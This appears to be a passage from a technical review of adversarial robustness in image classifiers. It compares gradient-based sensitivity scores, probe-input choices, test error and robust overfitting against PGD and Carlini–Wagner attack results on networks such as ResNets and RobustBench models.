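A separate test compared a standard ResNet18 with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training lowered the average Fisher norm by 66%, close to the 68% fall in the success rate of Carlini–Wagner attacks. The success rate of PGD attacks fell by only 13%, to 86.7%. The Fisher norm correctly identified the more robust network, but its fall matched the fall in attack success only for Carlini–Wagner, the attack used in training.

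Standard networks are harder to rank because strong attacks succeed against nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10, PGD succeeded against at least 99% of images for three of the four standard networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. On MNIST the success rates varied more, and a gradient norm sampled as in CLEVER ranked the networks in the same order as PGD's success rate. VGG16 had a norm of 0.40 and a success rate of 1%, the vision transformer 2.82 and 89%, ResNet18 3.17 and 91%, and DenseNet121 11.99 and 96%. This is encouraging, but it covers only four networks, and two of the success rates differ by only two percentage points.

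Comparisons between datasets worked poorly. ResNet18 was more vulnerable on ImageNet, where the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 95% of images, than on medical images, where it succeeded on 37%. The average Fisher norms suggested the opposite, at 1.11 on ImageNet and 5.95 on the medical images. Even a score that ranks networks well on one task may therefore be a poor guide to which of two tasks has the more vulnerable network.

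### A comparison on 38 systems

In the largest of these tests, Wang and colleagues compared CLEVER, linearised robustness and their own score, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), on 38 systems. Linearised robustness applies the margin-over-gradient formula at the image itself, so it needs only one gradient instead of the many CLEVER needs.

For each test, the evaluator had ten unlabeled photographs of faces or places, unrelated to the task. Each score used the network's own prediction as the correct label. The reference ranking came from 50-step PGD on images that every network in the group classified correctly, so differences in ordinary accuracy could not directly affect it.

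Nearly all the models were adversarially trained, but each of the four groups contained one standard model, which always had the lowest robust accuracy. A score that put that model last and ordered the others at random would be expected to have a pairwise agreement above one half. The table includes this expected value. Its other figures are averages over the two sources of photographs.

| Group | Models | Only the standard model placed correctly | CLEVER | Linearised robustness | SGA |
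|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, l2 attack | 13 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Classifiers, l-infinity attack | 14 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Vision-language classifiers | 7 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Generative vision-language models | 5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

SGA averaged 0.87 over the first three groups, compared with 0.81 for CLEVER and 0.79 for linearised robustness. On the 14 classifiers in the l-infinity group, CLEVER took about four minutes on one graphics processor and linearised robustness took 27 seconds.

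The high figures for the l2 group are less impressive than they look. Apart from the standard model, the group consists of three ResNet designs, each trained separately against perturbations of four sizes. Networks trained against larger perturbations were always more robust, whatever their design. Ranking the networks by the size of their training perturbations alone, with ties broken at random, would therefore score 0.92. CLEVER and linearised robustness scored below that, and SGA scored slightly above it.

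The l-infinity group is a better test because it includes several types of convolutional network and transformer from different research groups. All three scores still did much better than 0.57. Gradient masking also probably doesn't explain SGA's result here, since SGA agreed slightly more with published AutoAttack results (0.89 to 0.90) than with PGD.

The generative models answer questions about images in free text, so they have no fixed list of classes and therefore no margin. To compute CLEVER and linearised robustness, Wang and colleagues replaced the margin with 10 minus the loss on the model's own answer. CLEVER's agreement of 0.43, which is worse than guessing, may be due more to that substitute than to any failure of the gradients. SGA does not need a margin, but its agreement of 0.73 is barely above the 0.70 that a score can reach just by placing the one standard model correctly.

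Two other methods did no better than guessing overall. One, a single-step attack on the same ten photographs, had an average agreement of 0.48. With ten images, an attack's success rate can take only 11 values, so many models tie, and the study counts a tie as a disagreement. A gradient-based score gives a continuous value for every image, so it is better suited to very small samples.

### How Structural Gradient Alignment works

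SGA measures where in the image the network is sensitive and ignores the size of the gradient as far as possible. The idea comes from the observation that the gradients of adversarially trained networks loosely resemble the input image, while those of less robust networks look noisier. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports this observation in its summary of earlier work.

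A linear classifier suggests why resemblance might matter. Suppose the gap between two classes is a weighted sum of the pixels, with no added constant. Its gradient is then the list of weights, and the distance to the boundary is

distance = length of the image × cosine of the angle between image and gradient

If the image has a length of 10 and the cosine is 0.1, the boundary is 1 away. Doubling the cosine doubles the distance. Real networks are not linear, and SGA compares outlines instead of computing an angle, so this calculation is only a motivation for the score. Wang and colleagues say that no general theory yet links their score to robustness.

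SGA handles each photograph as follows:

1. Run the network and treat its prediction as the correct answer.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which takes one backward pass.
3. Replace each derivative with +1 or −1 according to its sign, or with 0 if it is too small to keep, and merge the colour channels into one grey picture.
4. Smooth this picture and a grey version of the photograph, then mark the strongest edges in each.
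5. Measure how well the two sets of edges match, and average the result over all the photographs.

One way to measure the match is to divide twice the number of shared edge pixels by the total number of edge pixels in both pictures. If each picture has 1,000 edge pixels and they share 300, the score is 600/2,000 = 0.3. A higher score should mean a more robust network.

SGA compares the signs of gradients, which avoids a scaling problem that affects Jacobian and Fisher norms. If training makes a network more confident and all its loss gradients become 100 times smaller, their signs and SGA's result stay the same, unless the evaluator discards derivatives below a fixed size. Severe masking could still disrupt the score, because a gradient that is exactly zero has no sign pattern to compare.

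Wang and colleagues tested whether the layout of each gradient matters by shuffling its pixels. They moved each pixel's colour values together and used the same shuffle for every model in a group. This keeps the size and sign of every value but destroys the layout. Average agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.62, so the layout carries information beyond the size of the gradients.

After shuffling, agreement was still 0.78 to 0.79 on the two groups of ordinary classifiers, close to what CLEVER and linearised robustness achieved in the l-infinity group. It fell below 0.5 on the two groups of vision-language models. Much of SGA's success on ordinary classifiers therefore does not depend on the layout. Some of it may come from gradient size, because certain settings keep only derivatives above a fixed threshold, and more derivatives pass it when the gradients are larger.

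### Choosing the settings

SGA has 4,608 possible combinations of settings, which control how many derivatives it keeps, how much it smooths, how strong an edge must be and how it compares the edges. Wang and colleagues tried four ways of choosing among them:

| How the evaluator chooses the settings | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| The combination that spreads the models' scores most widely | 0.84 |
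| A fixed combination chosen on a different group | 0.83 |
| The combination that best fits models with a known ranking | 0.85 |
| The combination that best fits the correct answer | 0.98 |

The first method needs no information about robustness and produced the SGA figures in the comparison above. But it makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the group, so an auditor with a single network can't use it. A fixed combination avoids this problem, but in the l-infinity group of classifiers it reached only 0.80, slightly below CLEVER. The third method gained little, even though the evaluator knew the correct order of every model in the group except one.

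The 0.98 figure overstates what better settings could achieve, because it comes from choosing the best combination in hindsight for each set of ten photographs. Five models can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a search through 4,608 combinations has many chances to find the right order by luck. The combinations all use the same gradients and are far from independent, but choosing the best one separately for each set still favours lucky matches.

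SGA also worked less consistently on some designs. Even with settings chosen in hindsight for each design, agreement was between 0.78 and 0.91 among the vision transformers, compared with about 0.98 among 12 ResNets. Transformers process an image in square patches, and their gradients often show the patches instead of the outlines of objects.

The PGD and SGA rankings differed most clearly on TeCoA4, a vision-language classifier. PGD ranked it the most robust of the seven models in its group, while SGA usually ranked it fifth. Moving TeCoA4 to fifth in the PGD reference ranking would raise SGA's agreement on photographs of faces from 0.80 to 0.97. Wang and colleagues suggest that SGA may measure a kind of robustness that PGD misses. They ran only PGD attacks on this group, so either ranking could be wrong, and a stronger set of attacks such as AutoAttack would help settle which.

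## Does it matter which inputs are used to probe the network?

The choice of probe inputs can greatly change how sensitive a network appears, but it often has little effect on which width in a family of networks appears most sensitive. An evaluator without data may therefore be able to find that width using random noise, but can't assume that a network's sensitivity on noise reflects its behaviour on photographs. However many probes the evaluator generates, a network could be insensitive at all of them and still be easy to attack on real images.

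Novak and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function x³ sin x. Its slope is never steeper than about 0.000004 between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, so the function looks constant there, but at x = 10 its slope is about −1,000.

### Sensitivity near the training images and away from them

To see whether networks behave similarly, Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and measured its sensitivity along ellipses through the space of possible images. Some ellipses passed through three training digits of different classes, some through three digits of the same class, and some only through random points. The random points had about the same length as the training images, so a difference in scale cannot explain the results.

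The Jacobian norm of the class probabilities fell sharply near each training digit but stayed level along the random ellipses. Between two training digits, the norm was higher when the digits belonged to different classes. A blend of two different digits is usually less realistic than a blend of two examples of the same digit, so this also suggests that the networks were less sensitive near realistic images.

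Novak and colleagues also counted how often a ReLU unit switched on or off along each path. The network is linear between switches, so frequent switching means frequent changes in its derivatives. Switching was also rarer near the training digits. They concluded that comparisons of networks should take the input domain into account. Their low sensitivity values were for training images, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms can be lower on training images than on test images.

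### Peaks that survive a change of probes

Demyanenko and colleagues measured the mean dimension of two-layer MNIST networks of many widths, trained with 20% label noise, using four kinds of probe:

- random pixels of plus or minus one, which give BMD
- pixels from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1
- pixels spread evenly between −1 and +1
- training images in which random values between −1 and +1 replace individual pixels

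The score peaked at the same width for all four probes. The curves for the binary and normal probes were identical, and the other two had a similar shape. However, Demyanenko and colleagues rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, so their comparison covers where the score peaks but not how high it is.

Gamba and colleagues did a similar test with their raw-score Jacobian norm. They measured their CIFAR-10 networks, trained with 20% label noise, on test images and on 50,000 samples of each of four kinds of noise. The score peaked at the interpolation threshold for every kind. Some of this noise still requires information about the data:

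| Probe inputs | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Random points on a sphere | Nothing |
| Evenly spread pixel values around the CIFAR-10 average | Mean and standard deviation of each colour channel |
| Normally distributed pixel values | The same |
| Images with strong random noise added | Real images |

An outside auditor may well have the means and standard deviations, because developers often publish them with a model so that users can prepare images correctly.

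### Why the two studies disagree about levels

Gamba and colleagues found that sensitivity on random noise closely matched sensitivity on the training images. This seems to contradict the ellipse experiment, but the two studies took derivatives of different outputs. Novak and colleagues used probabilities, whose derivatives shrink when a network is confident, as it usually is on images it has learned.

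A difference in confidence alone could make the probability Jacobian much larger on one input than on another. Suppose a ten-class network assigns 99% probability to one class on a training image and 10% to every class on noise. If the derivatives of the raw scores are the same size for both inputs, the probability Jacobian is about 26 times larger on noise, according to Novak and colleagues' approximate formula.

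There is some evidence that networks become less certain away from their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant. That constant was often close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input, which is 10% per class when ten classes are equally common.

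Confidence cannot explain the switching results, which don't depend on the probabilities. But the raw scores could be equally steep near the data and away from it, while their derivatives change direction more often away from it. Both studies would then be right about levels of sensitivity. Label noise may also have contributed, since fitting wrong labels could make Gamba and colleagues' networks steeper near their training images. Measuring both Jacobians on the same networks would help separate these explanations.

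The switching results may matter more for BMD than the Jacobian results. A linear function has a BMD of 1 however steep it is, so a ReLU network can have a BMD above 1 only because its units switch on and off. If units switch more often on random images than near real ones, BMD could overstate how strongly pixels interact on real images.

Near-constant predictions cause a different problem. They make the BMD estimate unreliable, as in Hoyt and Owen's impossible value for one MNIST digit.

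Differences between regions probably come mostly from training. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied untrained networks without bias terms. They proved that, under an l2 or l-infinity limit, the steepest gradient anywhere is usually at most √(1 + ln L) times the gradient at any one fixed input, up to a constant factor, where L is the number of hidden layers. For 20 layers, √(1 + ln L) is 2. The proof requires a layer width at least proportional to the number of inputs times L⁶, so it doesn't cover narrow networks like the one in the ellipse experiment, which had 200 units per layer.

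### Why the mean and variance are enough for random features

In a large random feature model, any independent probes with the same mean and variance give the same mean dimension. No single input has much weight in a feature's sum, so by the central limit theorem the sum is close to normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual inputs. The activation function therefore receives almost the same distribution of values from binary probes as from normal ones.

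The same reasoning applies to influence. Redrawing one input changes each sum only slightly, so the change in a feature is approximately its slope times the change in the sum. The average squared change depends on the input's variance but not on the rest of its distribution. Both parts of the BMD ratio therefore stay the same.

Changing the variance of the probes does change the level of the mean dimension. Values spread evenly between −1 and +1 have a variance of only 1/3, which keeps the sums closer to zero, where tanh is nearly linear. A single tanh feature has a mean dimension of 1.18 with binary probes and 1.05 with uniform ones.

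The argument fails if a function relies heavily on a few inputs. Consider two functions:

f = s₁s₂ + 10s₃²

h = s₄ + s₅s₆

| Probe inputs | Mean dimension of f | Mean dimension of h |
|---|---|---|
| Plus or minus one | 2 | 1.5 |
| Normal, mean 0 and variance 1 | 1.005 | 1.5 |

With binary probes, s₃² always equals 1, so the largest term in f has no effect on the score. With normal probes, that term accounts for nearly all the variance. The two kinds of probe have the same mean and variance but produce opposite rankings of the functions.

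Trained deep networks can resemble f more than a random feature model does. A 3 by 3 pixel convolutional filter on a grey image adds up only nine numbers, so their sum may not be close to normally distributed. Training also adjusts the filters to patterns such as edges, which independent random pixels rarely contain. Binary and normal probes agreed in Demyanenko and colleagues' networks, which is encouraging, but those networks had only two layers, and every first-layer unit received all 784 pixels.

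### Regions that give opposite trends

The trend can also depend on the probes. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) drew 100,000 random points from a region and counted how many had a decision boundary close by. They used regions around training images, regions around boundary points between images of different classes, and the whole range of possible inputs.

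They trained ten networks at each level of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. For convolutional networks trained on MNIST with standard gradient descent, more dropout improved test accuracy and reduced the amount of boundary near the training images, but increased it between the classes. Someone choosing the network with less boundary would therefore pick a different one depending on the region measured.

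Burfitt and colleagues left out the results for the whole input range because measurement noise made them less informative. They found that gradients far from the data were often so small that the computer rounded them to zero, especially after long training. When this happened, their attack worked poorly because it takes a single step based on the gradient's signs. BMD avoids this problem because it compares outputs instead of using gradients, but it still depends on the network's behaviour far from the data.

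### A network that random probes cannot expose

A simple construction shows how completely generated probes can fail. Let F be the score of any network that separates two MNIST digits, with pixels scaled from −1 to +1. Define a new function

f(x) = (1 − w) × 0.001x₁ + w × F(x)

where x₁ is the first pixel and w depends on the average of all 784 pixels. If the average is above −0.4, w is 0. If it is below −0.5, w is 1. In between, w changes steadily from one to the other.

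MNIST digits are mostly black, with an average pixel value of about −0.74, so f equals F on nearly all of them. Random inputs with pixels of plus or minus one average close to 0. The chance that such an input averages below −0.4, where f equals F, is less than 1 in 10²⁷. Estimating BMD from a thousand random inputs takes 785,000 evaluations, and the chance that f equals F on any of them is below 1 in 10²¹.

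The evaluator will therefore measure a BMD of 1 and a Jacobian norm of 0.001, whether F is robust or very easy to attack. No score computed from these outputs can distinguish the two cases. A large enough network can approximate f closely, so the problem isn't limited to formulas written by hand.

Using darker noise would expose this function, but w could depend on something else, such as how often neighbouring pixels match. For any finite list of probes that contains no real images, a function can be harmless within a tiny distance of every probe and still equal F near the real images. Drawing new probes after the network is finished prevents a developer from tailoring the network to individual probes, but the developer can still tailor it to the kind of noise, as the example shows.

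Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch, but the near-constant predictions and vanishing gradients described above are milder versions of the same problem, and they arise without any intent to deceive. An auditor who suspects deception has more reason to insist on real images.

### Bounds that cover every input

The product of the layers' spectral norms bounds the network's sensitivity at every input, so it doesn't depend on a choice of probes. Gamba and colleagues point out that this bound peaks at the interpolation threshold, which suggests that the trend extends beyond the training data. A low enough bound would also rule out steep regions that probes miss, but for deep networks the bound is usually too high to do so.

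The calculation must also include every layer that can enlarge a change in its input. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) studied layers that rescale their inputs to a fixed length in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*. If that length is 1, the layer multiplies inputs of length 0.01 by 100, along with small differences between them. They proved that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1. Multiplying only the weight norms would give 1, which is far too low. After training, standard batch normalisation usually rescales by stored averages, so an evaluator can treat it as a fixed layer and include its norm.

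A compromise is to bound the Lipschitz constant within a limited region. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computed guaranteed bounds for regions around 20 points in MNIST's valid input range. A network trained with a Jacobian penalty had lower bounds than an ordinary one at every region size. The bounds hold for every input in a region, including those that sampling would miss, but the evaluator still has to choose where to put the regions.

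### More realistic generated probes

An evaluator without task data can probe a network with images other than random noise. Wang and colleagues ranked networks using unrelated public photographs, and a generative model could supply artificial ones. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) found generated data much more useful than random noise for extracting information about a model, though it did not test sensitivity scores.

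Noise added to a realistic image can still be unrepresentative. Soleymani and colleagues treated an image as a grid whose rows are mixtures of a few basic patterns. They compared noise that only changed how these patterns were mixed with independent pixel noise, which introduces new patterns. At the same noise level, the pixel noise caused much larger drops in accuracy, confidence and margins on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one example, the patterned noise made a 5 look more like an 8 but left the prediction unchanged, while barely visible pixel noise changed the prediction.

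An evaluator comparing several networks can check how much the probes matter by repeating the measurement with binary noise, Gaussian noise and unrelated photographs. If the networks' order changes, the score depends too much on the probes to support a ranking. A consistent order makes the ranking more credible, though all the probes could still miss the same weakness.

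## Is test error a better warning of adversarial vulnerability?

Ordinary test error is a poor warning of adversarial vulnerability, because undefended networks have some of the lowest test errors but almost no resistance to attack. It is more useful for comparing networks that all have some defence. Error on attacked test images is far more informative, but it takes more work to measure and can also mislead.

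### What test error and the training gap leave out

Clean test error is measured only on unaltered test images, and CIFAR-10 has 10,000 of them. A network could classify every one correctly, and so have zero clean test error, but still misclassify images a short distance away.

The generalisation gap shows how far a network relies on features peculiar to its training images, but it has the same limitation because training and test accuracy both come from unaltered images. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, list both accuracies for three ResNet-50s, two of which had adversarial training under an l2 limit:

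| Perturbation limit in training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99.98% | 95.25% | 4.7 points |
| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 4.5 points |
| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 4.4 points |

The gap is almost the same for all three networks, although training against larger perturbations usually makes a network more robust, and always did in the l2 group that Wang and colleagues tested. Clean test error is nearly four times higher for the third network than for the first, so someone who relied on it would probably pick the network that is easiest to attack.

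### Clean and robust accuracy on RobustBench

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench for the 8/255 limit listed one standard network and 98 defended ones. Four of them have similar clean test errors but very different robust accuracies:

| Network | Clean test error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 5.22% | 0.0% |
| A defended WideResNet-28-10 | 6.31% | 63.89% |
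| Most robust network, a WideResNet-94-16 | 6.32% | 73.71% |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Network | 6.21% | 0.26% |

The first two networks share a design. The defended one, which was also trained on ten million synthetic images, has an error rate 1.1 percentage points higher on clean images but resists attacks on 64% of those images. The network that led Bunzel's survey is no longer first. An attack using BPDA, which gets around masked gradients, reduced its robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%.

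The network in the last row suggests that sensitivity scores could be misleading too. Its designers trained its Jacobian to resemble natural images, yet almost every attack succeeds. Structural Gradient Alignment gives high scores to networks whose gradients share the outlines of the image, so it might rate such a network too highly.

The standard network ranks third of the 99 in clean accuracy but ties for last in robust accuracy. Among the 98 defended networks, however, the network with higher clean accuracy is also more robust in about 70% of all possible pairs. This is likely because many recent defences use larger networks and millions of extra images, which can improve both accuracies.

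That 70% is not far below the pairwise agreement of 76% for linearised robustness and 82% for CLEVER on Wang and colleagues' l-infinity classifiers. The comparison is rough because those classifiers were trained on ImageNet. Still, a sensitivity score with 75% pairwise agreement on a pool of defended networks may add little for a developer who already knows the networks' clean accuracy.

Robustness also reduces clean accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Bunzel found that the ten most robust networks in each RobustBench ranking were 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate on clean images than the median ordinary network. So no fixed level of test error can separate robust networks from vulnerable ones.

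### How fitting wrong labels can hide a weakness

Fitting wrong labels gives a classifier the same weakness that Peng and Yang describe for regression. An attacker can move a test image to a nearby point where the network has memorised a wrong answer. If the region of wrong answers around that point is tiny, few unaltered test images fall inside it and test error barely changes. If 1% of training labels are wrong and a test image has 100 training images within the attacker's reach, the chance that at least one of them is mislabelled is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

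Sanyal and colleagues tested this idea with a task built from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to one image or the other, then flipped some of the labels. They tried to train a network to fit every label, then attacked it with 400 steps of PGD under an l-infinity limit of 64/255. When the examples varied a lot, the network memorised the wrong labels. For a range of label-noise levels, its test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose sharply. When the examples varied little, the network could not memorise the wrong labels, so its training error was high, but its test error and error under attack were both low.

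On the full MNIST dataset, the error under attack again rose much faster with label noise than test error did. Adversarial training only partly reduced the memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the training images, about 9,000 in all. A standard network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training labels, 994 of them random. About a tenth of the random labels would have been correct by chance, so the adversarially trained network must still have fitted roughly 7,000 wrong ones.

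In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, when a linear model fits noisy data exactly, its ordinary error shrinks to zero as the training set grows, while its error under attack goes to infinity.

For example, consider a model trained on 100 examples, where each input has one useful number and 10,000 faint ones that each have a variance of 0.0001 and are unrelated to the answer. The noise in each label is typically about 1. Each example's faint numbers form a vector of length about 1 that is nearly orthogonal to the others, so the model can fit the noise by adding a multiple of each vector to its weights. On a new input, the effects of these additions mostly cancel, increasing the squared error by only about 0.01. But the sum of the additions has a length of about 10, so an attacker can change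 the prediction by about 1 by shifting the input by 0.1 in the direction of that sum.

In this example, test error hardly reveals the vulnerability, while the Jacobian norm, at about ten, reveals it clearly. BMD does not detect it because the model is linear, so its BMD is exactly 1.

Hao and Zhang point out that without label noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true ones. They can't be longer than the true weights, so the error under attack stays bounded. It may still be higher than necessary, as Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, show. They compare exact fitting with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, and allow only attacks that leave the correct answer unchanged. With four inputs per training example, true weights of length 1 and perturbations of length 0.4, their formula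 gives these squared errors:

| Method | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge regression, penalty of 3 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Someone choosing a model by test error would prefer the exact fit, which does worse under attack than a model that always predicts zero. Donhauser and colleagues also found that stopping training early made small networks more robust at telling handwritten 1s from 3s, even after they removed doubtful labels from the data.

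The same pattern appears in recent regression experiments by Peng and Yang. They took a smooth estimate based on 80 noisy examples and made a second version that jumps close to the noisy label at each training input. Both versions had a median test error of 0.072. When an attacker could move the single input, which ranges from −2 to 2, by 0.05, the errors rose to 0.158 for the smooth version and 0.489 for the second.

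They also trained a network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. A developer watching only test error would have seen mild overfitting.

Experiments with random label noise probably exaggerate the danger from ordinary labelling mistakes. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, trained ResNet34s on CIFAR-10 with human labels, about 9% of which were wrong. Against PGD attacks, these networks were almost as robust as networks trained on clean labels, and more robust than those trained with random mistakes at the same rate. The human mistakes tended to involve unusual images, which have fewer ordinary images nearby.

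Paleka and Sanyal also prove that any classifier that fits noisy labels becomes vulnerable once the training set is large enough. But for MNIST with an l-infinity limit of 0.2, their theorem applies only with at least 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, so it can't explain the vulnerability that appears with 50,000. That vulnerability must depend partly on how networks fill in the space between training images.

### Robust test error and robust overfitting

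Robust test error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, measures vulnerability directly. It can rise during training even when the training is designed to reduce it.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked it during adversarial training. Robust error on the training images kept falling, but on test images it reached a minimum soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose. They call this robust overfitting. The table shows the lowest robust test error during training and the average over the last five epochs, both under PGD:

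| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Lowest | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | l-infinity, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Larger networks had lower robust error, but changing the size did not stop that error from rising late in training. Stopping early worked at least as well as any other single remedy that Rice and colleagues tried. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% for TRADES, then a leading defence. The lowest errors are slightly too low because Rice and colleagues used the test set to find them. A developer should choose the stopping point with a separate validation set.

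*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. Robust overfitting also occurs with Muon, a newer training algorithm. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), Muon reached 40% to 44% robust accuracy against several types of perturbation within 15 epochs, ahead of two older algorithms, but robustness could still drop sharply by the last checkpoint. The paper recommends choosing checkpoints by robust accuracy on validation images, not by clean accuracy.

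Clean accuracy can even improve while robustness collapses. This happens in catastrophic overfitting, a separate failure in which a network trained against a single-step attack learns to resist that attack but not stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) compares two checkpoints of a CIFAR-10 network only 100 training batches apart. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while robust accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

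Robust test error has its own weaknesses, because measuring it requires labelled images, a chosen perturbation limit and an attack strong enough to find the errors. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) reports that some ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 suddenly became much more accurate under PGD late in training, but had almost no accuracy under stronger attacks. The gains came from gradients that misled PGD, so a developer who chose a checkpoint by its PGD accuracy would have picked one that was not robust.

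### Error in random noise

Measuring errors on noisy test images is a middle course. It needs no attack and no gradients. The error rate in Gaussian noise determines the distance to a flat decision boundary, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* adds a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If noise with standard deviation s produces errors at a rate r below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within

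distance = s × z

of an image that the network gets wrong. Here z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability r.

For CIFAR-10 images and noise of 0.1 per input number, the distances are:

| Error rate in noise | l2 distance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

The noise has a length of about 5.5, so even at a 1% error rate, a typical noisy image is much closer to an error than to the original image. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error.

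The theorem gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, so a high error rate in noise proves that errors are close to many noisy images, but a low rate does not prove that they are far away. An attacker can reach small wrong regions that noise almost never hits. The theorem also limits the distance only from the noisy images, so estimating the distance from the original image still requires an assumption, such as a flat boundary.

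An evaluator without labels can count how often noise changes the network's prediction instead of how often it causes an error. This sensitivity score takes margins into account, unlike BMD and raw-score Jacobian norms. But it still requires images from the task, and it is linked in theory to l2 distance, not to the l-infinity limit used in most rankings.

### Weight statistics that predict test accuracy

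Martin, Peng and Mahoney studied weight-matrix statistics that can be computed without images. For each layer's weight matrix W, they compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the factors by which the layer stretches inputs in different directions. In well-trained networks, a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, and the number of eigenvalues of size x falls roughly as x^(−α). The statistics combine the values of α across layers, sometimes giving more weight to layers with a large top eigenvalue. These statistics distinguished well-trained networks from poorly trained ones better than norms did.

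Martin and colleagues compared these statistics with published test accuracies but did not test them against attacks. Predicting clean accuracy would not be enough, because a statistic that ranked the RobustBench networks perfectly by clean accuracy would place the standard network third of 99. To be useful as a warning, the statistics would have to measure an effect of adversarial training that is not reflected in clean accuracy, and a direct test is needed to find out whether they do.

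### Four cases

The table compares test error, sensitivity scores and attack results in four cases. In the second and third rows, the attack results are for the standard network and the most robust network on RobustBench, while the Fisher results come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two ResNet18s.

| Case | Clean test error | Sensitivity | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network near the interpolation threshold, trained on noisy labels | Warning: error peaks | Warning: BMD, Jacobian norms and the weights-only bound peak | No evidence: random pixel flips only |
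| Standard network that generalises well | No warning: 5.22% | Warning: higher Fisher norm. BMD: no evidence | 0.0% robust accuracy |
| Adversarially trained network | Slightly worse than standard: 6.32% | Lower Fisher norm. BMD: no evidence | 73.71% robust accuracy |
| Random feature model with the best regularisation | No warning: error falls steadily with size | BMD rises, then falls | No evidence |

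Only the second and third rows can be checked against an attack. In those rows, test error is slightly better for the vulnerable network, while the Fisher norm is better for the robust one. BMD has no result in either row.

For the first case, the closest attack results come from Sanyal and colleagues, who used PGD to test networks that had memorised wrong labels but did not choose those networks to be near the threshold. For the fourth, the closest results come from Vilucchio and colleagues, who studied a related model trained on perturbed examples. That model's vulnerability did not clearly follow either test error or the rise and fall of BMD that Demyanenko and colleagues found.

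RobustBench offers its networks for download, so an evaluator could start to fill the BMD gap by comparing its standard and defended WideResNet-28-10s.
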